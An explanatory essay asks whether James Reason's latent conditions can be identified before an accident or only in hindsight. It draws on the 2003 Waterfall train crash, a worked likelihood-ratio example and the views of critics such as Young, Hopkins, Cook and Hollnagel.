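# Whether latent conditions can be identified before an accident or only in hindsight

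## What is a latent condition, and what would it take to identify one in advance?

A latent condition is a weakness that exists in a system or organisation well before an accident and does no harm until it combines with something else. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the idea in the late 1980s after a run of disasters that included the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. Accident investigators in aviation, rail and other industries have since built their reports around it. How useful it is for prevention depends on whether people can recognise such weaknesses while they are still harmless, and critics doubt that they can.

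In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished two ways people contribute to accidents. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, train drivers and control room staff. Latent failures, his name at the time for latent conditions, are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for years. Their defining feature is that they are present well before anyone could recognise that an accident is under way. They come mostly from people far from the controls, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. A local trigger is the event or circumstance that turns a latent failure into an accident. It can be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of affairs, such as the cold night before the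 Challenger launch.

### The pedal on the Waterfall train

On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney in New South Wales, accelerated at full power for about a minute and overturned on a left-hand curve. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The train was a Tangara, a type that the State Rail Authority had run since 1988. According to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, the train entered the curve at about 117 km/h. The posted limit was 60 km/h, and the train would overturn on that curve at about 110 km/h.

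Tangaras had a "deadman system" to stop the train if the driver collapsed. The driver had to hold a foot pedal in a middle position or keep a handle twisted. If he let go of both, the power cut out and the emergency brakes came on. But a driver who slumped in his seat did not necessarily release the pedal. Investigators measured the pedals of this train and five others and found that they took 84 to 96 newtons to set, then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. Police volunteers who matched the driver's height and weight then feigned unconsciousness in a simulator. The tests showed that a person of more than 110 kg, with both feet well forward on the pedal, could keep it set without trying. The driver weighed about 118 kg. According to the archive catalogue Research Data Australia, a separate public inquiry, the Special Commission, concluded that he had suffered a sudden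 cardiac arrest and that the static weight of his legs had kept the pedal set.

In Reason's terms, the pedal was the latent condition and the cardiac arrest was the local trigger. Sources disagree about whether there was also an active failure. The ministry's investigators attributed one to the guard, who was at the other end of the train and neither called the driver nor applied his emergency brake. Railway Gazette reported that the head of the Special Commission also faulted the guard. But *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) lists Waterfall among rail accidents with no identifiable active errors, because the drivers could have done nothing to prevent them.

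### From pathogens to Swiss cheese

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each of a system's defences is a slice of cheese, each weakness in a defence is a hole, and an accident needs a hole in every slice to line up. At Waterfall the danger was a driver who collapsed with the power on. The first defence was the medical examination. The driver was obese and had a history of high blood lipids, which a thorough examination should have picked up, but State Rail's medical standards were too weak to ensure one. The second defence was the pedal, with the hole already described. The third should have been a vigilance control, which brakes the train unless the driver keeps giving signs of being alert. State Rail had these devices on several other kinds of train but not on Tangaras. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the version on State Rail's double-deck intercity trains would have prevented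 the accident. The last defence was the guard. Nobody had trained guards to recognise a speeding train, and this one realised that something was wrong only when the usual braking did not come, which was too late.

The ministry's investigators found that State Rail's medical procedures rested on an assumption that the deadman system was infallible. The two defences were therefore not separate slices, because a weakness in one had contributed to a weakness in the other. Multiplying the defences' failure rates as if they were independent would have made the system look safer than it was.

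Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the Swiss cheese model to a comparison with disease that Reason, who had spent two years in medical school, published in 1988. He proposed that latent failures are like "resident pathogens" in the body, which cause illness only in combination with outside factors such as stress. The drawing came from an evening in a pub in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched the layers of a productive organisation as overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in 2000 in a simplified version of the model for readers of the *British Medical Journal*.

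Wreathall also prompted the change of name from Reason's earlier terms, "latent errors" and "latent failures", by pointing out that a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been an error. The pedal is a fair example. Its manufacturer's lawyers argued that nobody can design a deadman pedal without limitations and that State Rail's specification had not required one. Whether or not that excuses the designers, the weakness was in the cab, and "latent condition" describes it without assigning fault.

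### Reason's five assumptions and his test

In the 1990 paper Reason drew five general assumptions from the comparison with disease:

1. The likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of pathogens in the system. All systems have some, and the more there are, the greater the chance that a given set of them will meet the triggers it needs.
2. Systems that are more complex, opaque and tightly coupled (so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others) contain more pathogens. Simpler systems probably need fewer pathogens for an accident, since they have fewer defences.
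3. The higher a person's position in an organisation, the greater his or her opportunity to create pathogens.
4. It is virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers, though people could and should anticipate some. Pathogens, by contrast, are open to assessment by someone with adequate access and knowledge of the system.
5. Safety specialists would therefore do better to find and neutralise latent failures than to concentrate on preventing active ones.

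A pathogen can be examined before an accident because it already exists, whereas a trigger lies in the future. At Waterfall, nobody could have known which driver would collapse on which stretch of line, but anyone who sat in the cab could feel whether the pedal stayed down. In Larouzee and Le Coze's summary of the 1988 version, pathogens can be detected beforehand; by 1990 Reason had made this conditional on access and knowledge. But in his fourth assumption, "assessing" a pathogen could mean either establishing that it exists or judging how much it matters. His first assumption makes this difference easy to overlook, because if the number of pathogens determines the risk, nobody needs to know which one is dangerous.

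Reason called his pathogen metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and compared it with accident proneness, the largely discredited idea that certain people are by nature liable to accidents. That theory failed when researchers found that different people had the most accidents at different times, and when they largely failed to find an accident-prone personality. Reason wrote that the pathogen idea would fail too if latent failures "could only be identified retrospectively" and in relation to one particular accident. To avoid this, researchers would need a set of general indicators of a system's health, comparable to blood pressure or a white cell count, and would have to demonstrate clear connections between those indicators and the liability to accidents across many kinds of systems and accidents.

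The paper's main data fall far short of this standard. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and listed 387 root causes. Reason calculated that at least 92% of the causes were man-made and that operators had initiated only about 8%. These figures support his view of where trouble starts, but they don't show how common the same deficiencies were in plants that had no events to report. Without that comparison, nobody can distinguish a warning sign from a normal feature of nuclear plants. Reason did cite one study that made the right kind of comparison, Kjellén's 1983 study of safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. Top management's concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by the quality of the company's safety information system. Later researchers have tried to build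 fuller sets of indicators.

Reason distinguished general types of failure from their specific instances, which he called tokens. Deficient training, for example, is a type that can appear as many tokens, from ignorance of the system to undue time pressure. He argued that indicators of latent conditions should track types, because correcting one type could remove a whole class of tokens, whereas the unsafe acts at the end of the causal chain are mostly unforeseeable and "occasionally quite bizarre".

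### Finding, ranking and forecasting

Identifying a latent condition in advance can mean finding, ranking or forecasting. Finding means establishing that a flaw exists. Ranking means judging which known flaws are most dangerous. Forecasting means stating how likely an accident is, where it will happen or what kind it will be. State Rail's handling of the pedal shows that an organisation can find a flaw and still fail at ranking and forecasting.

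An instructor at a State Rail training unit found the problem in November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service. He wrote to the project manager that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal if he placed his feet at the front of the plate, and that jamming his feet under the cab heater had the same effect. The manufacturer replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce this. In March 1991 it conceded that legs alone could in theory hold the pedal if the driver weighed more than 115 kg, which is within 5 kg of the threshold that simulator tests established twelve years later. The investigators knew which letters to search for because of hindsight, but the letters existed long before the crash. State Rail had nevertheless lost track of what the instructor found. Five days after the crash, a driver described the heater trick in an incident report, and State Rail treated it as new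 in its papers on the matter.

Ranking the hazard went worse. State Rail had a Priority Hazard List by 2002, but the pedal was not on it. The World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet that covered the inquiry, counted at least three reports between 1992 and 1996 that found the device inadequate. The same outlet (2003) reported the testimony of an expert named Anderson, who had raised the danger in 1994 and 1999, called it a "significant risk" and recommended a vigilance control. A rail steering committee rejected his recommendation, arguing that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The committee could have tested this claim with a few heavy volunteers on a moving train. The ministry's investigators ran a similar test in a Tangara's spare cab after the accident, and the results agreed with those from the simulator. Reason's paper calls the committee's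 kind of response "encapsulation", the sociologist Ron Westrum's term for when an organisation keeps the people who report a problem but disputes what they have observed.

The pedal's priority was less obvious before the crash than it seems in hindsight. The NSW Ministry of Transport investigators listed twenty organisational factors behind the crash and thirteen other deficiencies that had not directly contributed to it, including misplaced speed boards and loose emergency equipment under the guard's seat. Before January 2003 all of these existed in an organisation that was logging about 1,000 incident reports a month. Critics such as Young and colleagues object that it takes an accident to reveal which conditions were the pathogens. But at least one argument for ranking the pedal high did not depend on the crash. State Rail had designated only two controls against a driver's collapse, the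 deadman system and the guard, so a known defect in either removed half of the protection.

Anderson warned of a kind of failure, an unconscious driver whose leg holds the pedal down, but none of the warnings that the investigators quote estimates its likelihood or singles out a stretch of line. A forecast would have had to combine how often drivers collapse at the controls, how many of them are heavy enough and sit with their feet in the wrong place, how often a guard fails to brake in time, and how often the track ahead contains a curve sharp enough to overturn the train. State Rail could have counted the heavy drivers, but it had much less information about how guards would respond. The outcome also depended on a small difference in speed. At 110 km/h the train might have stayed upright on that curve, though it might then have derailed on the next one. Even a careful forecaster in the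 1990s would presumably have estimated a small yearly probability, and neither the years without such a crash nor the crash itself could have proved that estimate wrong.

Someone might also forecast accidents well without finding the flaw. An assessor who looked for Reason's failure types could have asked to see State Rail's register of hazards. The investigators found no evidence that one existed. The assessor could have marked the organisation down for that without knowing about the pedal, but the mark would have meant little until somebody had shown that railways without registers have more accidents. In 2001, however, officers of the state's rail safety regulator accepted State Rail's safety management system, which described the register as periodically reviewed.

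## If every organisation has latent conditions, can they predict anything?

State Rail's missing hazard register would have been a poor warning sign if most railways lacked one, including the many that run for years without a fatal crash. Young and colleagues, who were writing for air safety investigators, have a similar doubt about latent conditions in general. Their main aim was to get investigators to pay more attention to what pilots and train drivers do, so they make the case in scattered remarks. Put together, with one point they take from Reason, the remarks come to roughly this:

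1. Latent conditions are often present all the time, whether or not an accident follows.
2. Anyone who investigates an organisation will find room for improvement, and a more exhaustive inquiry will find more of it.
3. Only the accident reveals which of these conditions were pathogens.
4. Therefore, if someone listed an organisation's latent conditions before an accident, the list would not show whether an accident was coming or what would cause it.

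The conclusion is stronger than anything Young and colleagues wrote. They argued that it is harsh to call something a latent failure after an accident if the staff, and even the regulator, would have thought it insignificant beforehand. But anyone who wants to use latent conditions to anticipate accidents has to address the stronger conclusion, because it seems to follow from the premises.

"Present all the time" can mean that a condition persists for years in one organisation, or that it exists in many organisations at once. The Waterfall pedal persisted in State Rail's Tangaras for about fourteen years, so nobody could have predicted the day of the crash from knowing about it. Young and colleagues mention that investigators traced the latent conditions behind the Challenger disaster back nine years. Every earlier shuttle flight took place in that period and landed safely. But a flaw can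 persist in one place without being common elsewhere. State Rail itself had other trains with a vigilance control, so people could still have used the flaw to tell more dangerous trains from safer ones.

Two cases from aircraft maintenance fit the critique better. Reason and his co-authors blamed insufficient stocks and badly labelled stock drawers in part for an accident in which a BAC 1-11 airliner lost a windscreen. Reason also attributed a Boeing 737's emergency landing in 1995 to understaffing and communication errors during maintenance. Most maintenance bases have presumably been short of staff or parts at some time, and very few have caused an accident as a result.

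The claim that longer inquiries find more causes is plausible. The nuclear industry figures that Reason used in 1990 average about two root causes per event, whereas the ministry's investigators listed twenty organisational factors behind Waterfall alone. The average nuclear event is unlikely to have had a tenth as many causes, but a fatal crash gets a much longer investigation. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason noted as early as 1988 that almost any accident analysis would find latent conditions, and that deeper investigations would concentrate on them more. He saw this as a reason to look for them before an accident.

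The premise that only an accident reveals latent conditions is the most doubtful of the three. It is probably true of the stock drawers but not entirely true of the pedal, because State Rail had so few other defences against a driver's collapse.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Everybody has a blood pressure, but doctors still learn something from measuring it because some people's is higher than others'. Similarly, all organisations could have latent conditions, while those that later have accidents have more of them, or worse ones. Reason already assumed in 1990 that latent conditions are everywhere, and his critics agree. They leave open whether the number or kind of conditions differs between organisations that later have accidents and those that do not, and nobody can settle that without data on both groups.

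### What Reason conceded

Reason himself had already written, in a 1997 book, that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards tracing accidents to errors distant in time and place. Larouzee and Le Coze call this possibly the first criticism of his accident model. Three pages later, in a line that Young and colleagues quote, he wrote that finding and removing latent conditions in advance was still the best way to make a system safer. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about how far back investigators should go to explain an accident and the second is about what managers should do before one happens.

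Young and colleagues say they cannot argue with the second statement. They grant that the search for latent conditions has produced recommendations that made organisations safer, even where the conditions were only weakly connected to the accident. They also don't claim that active errors are easier to foresee. They cite Kirwan, a human reliability specialist, to support the point that an analyst with a task description can predict what people might leave out much more easily than what other actions they might take.

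Reason went further in two conference talks in late 2003, one in London and one in Sydney. Young and colleagues report that he made five points about what he called remote factors, meaning contributions a long way upstream of the accident:

- Remote factors have little causal specificity.
- They are outside the control of system managers and mostly intractable.
- Many systems share their impact.
- The more exhaustive an inquiry is, the more likely it is to identify them.
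- They do not discriminate between an organisation that is running normally and one that is having an accident, whereas factors closer to the event ("proximal" ones) do.

He added that the organisational approach might be reaching diminishing returns for prevention, and that perhaps investigators should "revisit the individual".

The lack of causal specificity was already visible in Reason's 1990 paper, which described what he called a many-to-many mapping between management's deficiencies and the states of mind that lead people to make mistakes. Poor training can result in high workload, time pressure or ignorance of the system. Time pressure can also result from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures or failures of maintenance. An inspector therefore can't say what poor training will lead to, nor can an investigator be sure what caused time pressure.

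The statement that remote factors do not discriminate is the most damaging of the five to the case for prediction. How much Reason concedes by it depends on what counts as remote. The pedal was a latent condition, but it was directly under the driver's foot, about as proximal as a factor can be. The specification that had allowed such a pedal was remote. Reason could accept all five points and still expect a test of pedals to identify dangerous trains.

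Reason's 2003 statement is hard to reconcile with his earlier interest in using "general indicators" of top-level decision making to diagnose organisations. Yet the evidence he cited in 1990 supports those indicators. In Kjellén's comparison of safe and unsafe companies, top management's concern with safety distinguished the two groups better than any other factor, and it is hard to think of a more remote one. Kjellén studied occupational accidents, which are much more frequent than train crashes and may have different causes, so his finding doesn't refute the 2003 statement. But it suggests that Reason stated the point too generally, or that Young and colleagues' summary of his talks leaves out some qualification.

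The third concession dates from 2006, when Reason and his co-authors wrote that the Swiss cheese model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" (quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze). They thought Freud's models, among others, shared this weakness. They wrote that no crucial experiment could lead anyone to reject the model, but that it was "never intended to be a scientific model on that level".

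The 2006 admission is hard to reconcile with the test Reason set in 1990, when he named a finding that would refute the pathogen idea. The best way to reconcile them is probably to separate the drawing from the hypothesis that organisations with more pathogens have more accidents. An investigator can fit the drawing to any accident by adding a slice or a hole where the facts require one, so no accident can count against it. But if researchers scored several hundred plants, waited some years and found that the plants with the worst scores had no more accidents than the rest, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The admission is therefore correct about the drawing, but the hypothesis still has to pass the test.

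It is still a retreat, however. In 1990 Reason was trying to turn the metaphor into a theoretical framework. Larouzee and Le Coze, who defend the Swiss cheese model, value it mainly as a picture that engineers, managers and regulators can share. That may be a good reason to keep using the model, but it is not evidence that latent conditions predict accidents.

### Two flaws in a thousand plants

An invented example shows how much it matters that a flaw is common. Suppose an industry has 1,000 plants and 10 of them have a major accident over some period, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that inspectors visited every plant beforehand and recorded whether its written procedures were out of date and whether anyone had disconnected an alarm.

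| Flaw | Among the 10 plants with an accident | Among the 990 without | Risk at plants with the flaw | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date procedures | 10 | 900 | 10 in 910, or 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Disconnected alarm | 8 | 99 | 8 in 107, or 7.5% | 8 |

Every plant that had an accident had out-of-date procedures, but so did 900 plants that had no accident. An inspector who finds out-of-date procedures should therefore raise the estimated risk of an accident only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Disconnected alarms are a much better sign of risk, even though two of the plants that had accidents had no disconnected alarms, because they are rare at plants that had no accident.

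The likelihood ratio in the last column expresses this difference. It is the share of accident plants that have the flaw, divided by the share of other plants that have it:

likelihood ratio = P(flaw, given an accident) ÷ P(flaw, given no accident)

The ratio is 100% divided by 91%, or 1.1, for the procedures and 80% divided by 10%, or 8, for the alarms. A ratio of 1 means that the flaw gives no information about which plants will have accidents. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of an accident before the inspection gives the odds after it. The odds before the inspection are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Finding a disconnected alarm raises them to 8 to 99, which is a risk of 8 in 107.

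Even the better sign gives a poor forecast for any single plant. A regulator who predicted an accident at all 107 plants with a disconnected alarm would be wrong about 99 of them. A sign would need a ratio of 99 before an accident at a plant with that sign became as likely as not. A flaw present in all ten accidents would reach that ratio only if no more than 10 of the other 990 plants had it. The required ratio rises as accidents get rarer. If one plant in 10,000 had an accident, it would be 9,999. Major accidents in well-defended industries are rare, so inspectors seem unlikely ever to find a single flaw this informative.

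A regulator with a limited number of inspectors could still use the alarms to decide which plants to visit. The inspectors would reach eight of the ten plants heading for an accident by visiting about 11% of all plants. The risk at those plants is about 33 times the risk at the other 893, where only two accidents happen. So a likelihood ratio of 8 is high enough for ranking plants but far too low for forecasting which of them will have an accident. The out-of-date procedures are useless for both purposes, because the inspectors would have to visit 910 plants.

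Ten accidents are too few to show that procedures matter more than this, even though none of the 90 plants with up-to-date procedures had one. If chance alone decided which ten plants had accidents, all ten would still fall outside those 90 about 39% of the time.

The ratio also depends on which cases one compares. Every Tangara had the pedal, so among Tangara journeys its likelihood ratio was exactly 1, and the pedal did not discriminate between the Waterfall journey and the thousands before it. If one compared Tangaras with trains that had a vigilance control, the ratio could have been well above 1. Reason's statement that remote factors do not discriminate between normal states and accidents is about likelihood ratios, so it has no definite meaning until someone says which normal states to compare. A flaw can have a ratio of 1 and still be a cause of an accident, as the pedal was at Waterfall.

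### The number of possible combinations

So far the example has treated flaws one at a time, whereas Reason held that accidents come from several factors together, each necessary and none sufficient. An inspector who accepted this would want to look for dangerous sets of flaws, but there are a great many sets to check. A plant with 100 known flaws has 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 sets of three and more than 3.9 million sets of four. An analyst who spent one minute on each set of three would need about 67 forty-hour weeks for a single plant, without considering any triggers.

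Experience narrows the list very slowly. If each of the ten accidents in the example came from one set of three flaws, the industry would have learned about ten sets at most. This is the best support for the critics' argument, because even an organisation that has found all its flaws may be unable to tell which of them can combine to cause an accident until one happens.

But analysts can rule out most of the sets, because the flaws in them are unrelated and so harmless in combination. At Waterfall, a misplaced speed board and a loose piece of emergency equipment would not have made a driver's collapse more dangerous, whereas weak medical standards and a defective pedal would, since both were flaws in the protection against it. Suppose the 100 flaws divide evenly among 20 hazards, with five flaws in the defences against each. Each hazard then has ten sets of three, which makes 200 in all,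 and a competent team could go through them in a few days.

The reduction depends on the team putting each flaw under the right hazard, and accidents often involve unexpected connections. When the Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour with its bow doors open, its nose was low in the water, which Reason attributed to an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. An analyst listing defences against flooding at sea might well have put the docking facilities under loading. So the figure of 161,700 overstates the problem for someone who understands how the defences work, but the figure of 200 leaves out any connections that person has missed.

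### Could the number of flaws carry the information?

If Reason's first assumption is right and the risk depends on the total number of pathogens, an assessor could get round the problem by counting them.

The number of possible combinations of flaws makes a particular accident hard to foresee, but it also supports this idea. A plant with 50 flaws has 19,600 possible sets of three, while a plant with 100 has 161,700. If every set had the same small chance of being triggered, the plant with twice as many flaws would have about eight times the risk. A regulator would have good reason to inspect that plant first, even though nobody could say how an accident there would happen.

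Several signs together can also predict more than one alone. Suppose that inspectors find a second flaw as informative as the disconnected alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 8, and that the two flaws occur independently both among the accident plants and among the rest. The ratios then multiply to 64, and the risk at a plant with both flaws is about 39%. A third such flaw would raise it to about 84%. That is close to a usable forecast, although only about half of the accident plants would have all three flaws.

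But the flaws are unlikely to be independent. The same careless manager may let staff disconnect alarms and skip maintenance, and then the second flaw adds little to what the inspectors already knew. In the extreme case, where every plant with one flaw also has the other, the second flaw adds nothing and the risk stays at 7.5%. It is also unrealistic to assume that every set of flaws is equally dangerous. A plant with 100 trivial flaws may be safer than one with three serious flaws that all affect the same defence.

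Since the assumptions are doubtful, only observation can settle whether counts predict anything. Surgery is convenient to study because operations are numerous and short, and their outcomes are soon known. According to *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, the surgeon Marc de Leval worked with Reason on a study in which trained researchers watched 21 surgeons at 16 British hospitals perform 243 arterial switch operations, a procedure on children's hearts. They recorded major failures, which were likely to threaten the patient's life if nobody compensated for them, and minor failures, which were unlikely to have serious consequences on their own. Both were common. Importantly, the observers recorded failures as they happened, whether the operation went well or badly.

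A smaller study of the same kind shows why counts might be predictive even when mere presence is not. *Depicting adverse events in cardiac theatre* reports what Barach and colleagues observed in heart operations on 102 children. A typical operation had about one major event and 18 minor ones, and the number of minor events ranged from 2 to 54. Because every operation had at least two, the presence of a minor event had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and could not have predicted anything, but the number of minor events varied enough that it could have.

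Barach and colleagues found that major events correlated with bad outcomes. They also found more major events in longer and more complex operations, so part of the correlation may exist because difficult cases produce both more events and sicker patients. The observers in both studies counted things that went wrong during the operation. Most of these are closer to active failures than to latent conditions, and a link between them and bad outcomes would fit Reason's 2003 remark that proximal factors are the ones that discriminate. The surgical studies are therefore a good model for a test of latent conditions, but they are not such a test themselves.

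A proper test would need assessors to count latent conditions at many sites before anyone knew which would have accidents. They would have to use the same checklist and spend the same time at each site. Otherwise the count would partly measure how hard they had looked, and an organisation that encouraged its staff to report problems would appear worse than one that discouraged them. They would also have to allow for size and for the danger of the work, since a large refinery has more of everything than a small one. Finally, they would need enough accidents to compare, and at a base rate of 1%, only about one would be expected among 100 plants.

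The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as one flaw, and they might not. They could count the Waterfall pedal as one flaw, or count the force that held it down and the cab heater under which a driver could jam his feet as two. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Perneger in which only 30% of the health professionals who said they were comfortable with the Swiss cheese model identified an active error as one of the holes. A checklist with written definitions would help, but we can't expect comparable counts from people who share only the metaphor.

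### Why accident reports are not enough

Researchers seldom have data like these. They usually have accident reports, which are detailed and public. In the example of the thousand plants, ranking conditions by how often they appear in such reports would give the wrong order. Someone who read the ten accident reports would find out-of-date procedures in all ten and disconnected alarms in eight, and would conclude that the procedures were the more important warning sign. More reports would give a more precise estimate of how common each flaw is at plants that had accidents, but a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how common it is at plants that had none, which accident reports cannot show.

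Counts of latent conditions have the same problem. If accident reports list twenty on average, nobody can tell whether that is high without knowing how many an equally thorough investigation would find at an organisation that had not had an accident. The problem also applies to human error, the factor the critics prefer. Young and colleagues cite the often-quoted statistic that human error plays a major part in more than two-thirds of accidents. That may be true, but something minor went wrong in every one of the 102 heart operations. If errors are nearly as common on uneventful flights, they do little to predict an accident either.

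Accident reports have other uses. They can show how a flaw causes harm, as the simulator tests did for the pedal. They can also show that an accident can happen without the flaw. In the example, the two accidents at plants with working alarms would be enough to show this.

Researchers can get the missing data without inspecting a whole industry. They could look for the same flaws in the ten plants that had accidents and in a random sample of, say, 40 that did not. On average they would find out-of-date procedures at about 36 of the 40 and disconnected alarms at about 4, which is enough to show that disconnected alarms are the better sign. Kjellén took roughly this approach when he matched safe and unsafe companies. The researchers would need another source for the base rate of accidents, because they chose the proportion of accident plants themselves. They would also need records from before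 the accidents, since a plant usually changes afterwards. The assessors should not know which plants had accidents, because they would probably search those plants harder and find more flaws.

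## Does preventing accidents require predicting them?

Safety managers usually have to choose repairs without data of this kind. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, argues that they can still prevent accidents, because they don't need to predict them to do so. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defended the Swiss cheese model against two critics who he thinks misread it: Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and Sidney Dekker, a prominent writer on safety. His defence depends on what people mean when they call something a cause.

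### Necessary, sufficient and statistical causes

A sufficient cause always leads to the outcome if other relevant factors stay the same. The fall of the first domino in a row is sufficient to bring down the last, so anyone watching can predict the result. A necessary cause, or "but-for" cause, is one without which the outcome would not have happened. In the Swiss cheese model, each failed defence is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient. The Waterfall pedal fits this description. The train would have stopped if the pedal had come up when the driver collapsed, but Tangaras had run for years with the same pedal and no such crash.

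Hopkins holds that investigators need to identify only necessary causes. If they know that the train would have stopped but for the pedal, they know a way to prevent a repeat, even if no one could have foreseen the first crash.

Hopkins acknowledges that every accident has infinitely many necessary causes. A worker hurt on the job, for example, would have been unharmed if he had stayed at home that day. Hopkins's rule is to concentrate on causes that somebody can control. This excludes the absurd causes but leaves many others. Someone at State Rail or its regulator could presumably have controlled most of the twenty organisational factors behind Waterfall, and the rule does not rank them.

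Some claims that a safeguard would have prevented the accident are also less certain than others. A vigilance control would very probably have stopped the train, but it is harder to say whether a doctor who examined the driver thoroughly would have barred him from driving trains.

Hopkins mentions a third meaning of "cause" in a footnote, the statistical cause. Smoking is a statistical cause of lung cancer because the two are associated, the association remains when researchers try to control for other influences, and a plausible theory explains it. One smoker who never gets cancer does not refute it. Hopkins says statistical causes allow predictions about probabilities, though not certain ones. A likelihood ratio well above 1 is initial evidence of such a cause, but researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a careless manager who causes both the flaw and the accidents.

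Hopkins's defence depends on this third kind of cause more than a footnote suggests. He writes that recommendations based on but-for causes can be expected to make similar accidents less likely, which is a prediction about probabilities. The pedal was necessary for the crash at Waterfall, but a train can overturn without it, since a conscious driver can also take a curve too fast. Replacing the pedal would remove only the part of the risk that depends on it, and the analysis of a single crash can't show how large that part is. Hopkins is right that nobody has to forecast a particular accident to prevent it, but he has not shown that people can choose what to fix without estimating likelihoods.

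### Fitness against whatever comes next

Reason also argued that managers can improve safety without knowing which accident is coming. In the last chapter of *The Human Contribution*, *In Search of Safety*, Reason (2008) compared a system to an egg on a tray that keeps tilting. An egg balanced on an upturned bowl will soon fall off, while an egg inside the bowl will usually stay put. Whoever moves the egg into the bowl doesn't need to know which way the tray will tilt next.

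He recommended a "long-term fitness programme" for organisations. Managers would regularly assess and improve basic processes such as design, maintenance, planning, scheduling and budgeting, instead of setting targets for fewer accidents, which they only partly control. He imagined comparable organisations ranging from the greatest resistance to hazards they can attain while staying in business to the greatest vulnerability they can survive, with most near the middle.

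Reason expected an organisation's position between these extremes to have only a "very tenuous" relationship with its accident record, because luck "can afflict the deserving and protect the unworthy". Simple arithmetic supports him. If one company has a 1% chance of a major accident each year and another has a 3% chance, their chances of getting through ten years without one are about 90% and 74%, so neither board could learn much from its own clean record.

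This is why managers need something other than accident counts to guide them, but it also makes the fitness programme hard to test. Reason describes the basic processes as "known to influence the likelihood of bad events". That is a claim about statistical causes, so one company's record can't confirm it. Researchers would have to compare many companies, as they compared people who exercised with people who did not.

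The programme also involves ranking. Reason accepted that managers' resources are finite, and he wanted them to identify the conditions "most needing correction". He thought they would have to keep doing this, because managers who go a long time without an accident forget to be afraid and move money back into production.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model on more practical grounds. They call it a boundary object, meaning it is defined loosely enough that people from different professions can interpret it differently and still use it to coordinate their work. They quote Reason's remark that the truth about accidents is mostly unknowable and matters less than "practical utility". By that standard, the model should be judged on whether people who use it make better decisions. Larouzee and Le Coze point to its sustained use in high-risk industries and its role in shifting attention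 from individuals to organisations, but a tool's popularity is weak evidence that it prevents accidents.

In Perneger's survey of health professionals, most respondents understood that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose the option of adding a barrier. At Waterfall, the most reliable remedy was to add a barrier, the vigilance control that Tangara trains lacked. Picturing a system as slices with holes may lead people to look for holes to plug and overlook the option of adding another slice.

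### Flaws as part of normal work

Other safety researchers think it is a mistake to put most of the effort into looking for defects. Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, set out this view in eighteen short points in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). His subject was patient safety, but he meant the points to apply equally to transport and power generation.

Cook agrees with Reason that a catastrophe takes a combination of small failures, and he also uses the word "latent". But he thinks complex systems cannot run without many flaws, so they are always partly broken, and that the mix of flaws keeps changing as technology, staff and work routines change. In his view, the removal of latent failures is limited mainly by cost, but also by the difficulty of seeing beforehand how a particular flaw could contribute to an accident.

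Cook is equally sceptical about repairs made after an accident. Since the pattern of flaws keeps changing, an identical accident is already extremely unlikely, and a measure aimed at preventing it achieves little. It may even do harm, because most such measures make the system more complex and so make new flaws harder to detect. According to Cook, accidents stay rare because people continually adapt. They move resources to where they expect heavy demand, prepare ways to retreat from trouble and watch for early signs of it. To do this well, they need experience of how the system behaves near its limits.

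Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist, calls his version of this approach Safety-II. He wants safety management to ensure that as many things as possible go right, rather than that as few as possible go wrong. He argues that work usually succeeds because people adjust to uncertainty and conflicting goals in their everyday work, so managers should study ordinary work as well as failures. Hollnagel and David Woods belong to the resilience engineering school, which, according to Larouzee and Le Coze, regards error as a by-product of how people adapt. Nobody can eliminate these errors, but people usually recover from them, and an organisation can make recovery easier. Dekker, too, traces disasters to "normal work done by normal people in normal organisations" (quoted by Hopkins). He objects that people who picture an accident as a line through holes will check components one by one and overlook the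 system as a whole.

Cook's claim that flaws change constantly is truer of some flaws than others. Staff shortages come and go, but the Tangara pedal had the same defect in 2003 as in 1988. His point about identical accidents is also weaker than it looks, because the benefit of a repair depends on all the accidents it would prevent. Another heavy driver was very unlikely to collapse at Waterfall station, but a collapse somewhere on the network was much more likely, and every Tangara had the pedal.

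His warning about complexity is harder to dismiss. Reason himself had written in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it. An estimate of a new safeguard's value should therefore subtract the risk it adds.

The two programmes would often lead to the same discoveries. Jamming one's feet under a Tangara's cab heater defeated a defence, and it was the kind of adaptation that Hollnagel would study. A researcher who rode in the cabs and asked drivers how they got through a shift might have heard about it years before the crash. Training guards to recognise a speeding train would have closed a hole in the last slice of Reason's model and improved what Cook would regard as the capacity to recover.

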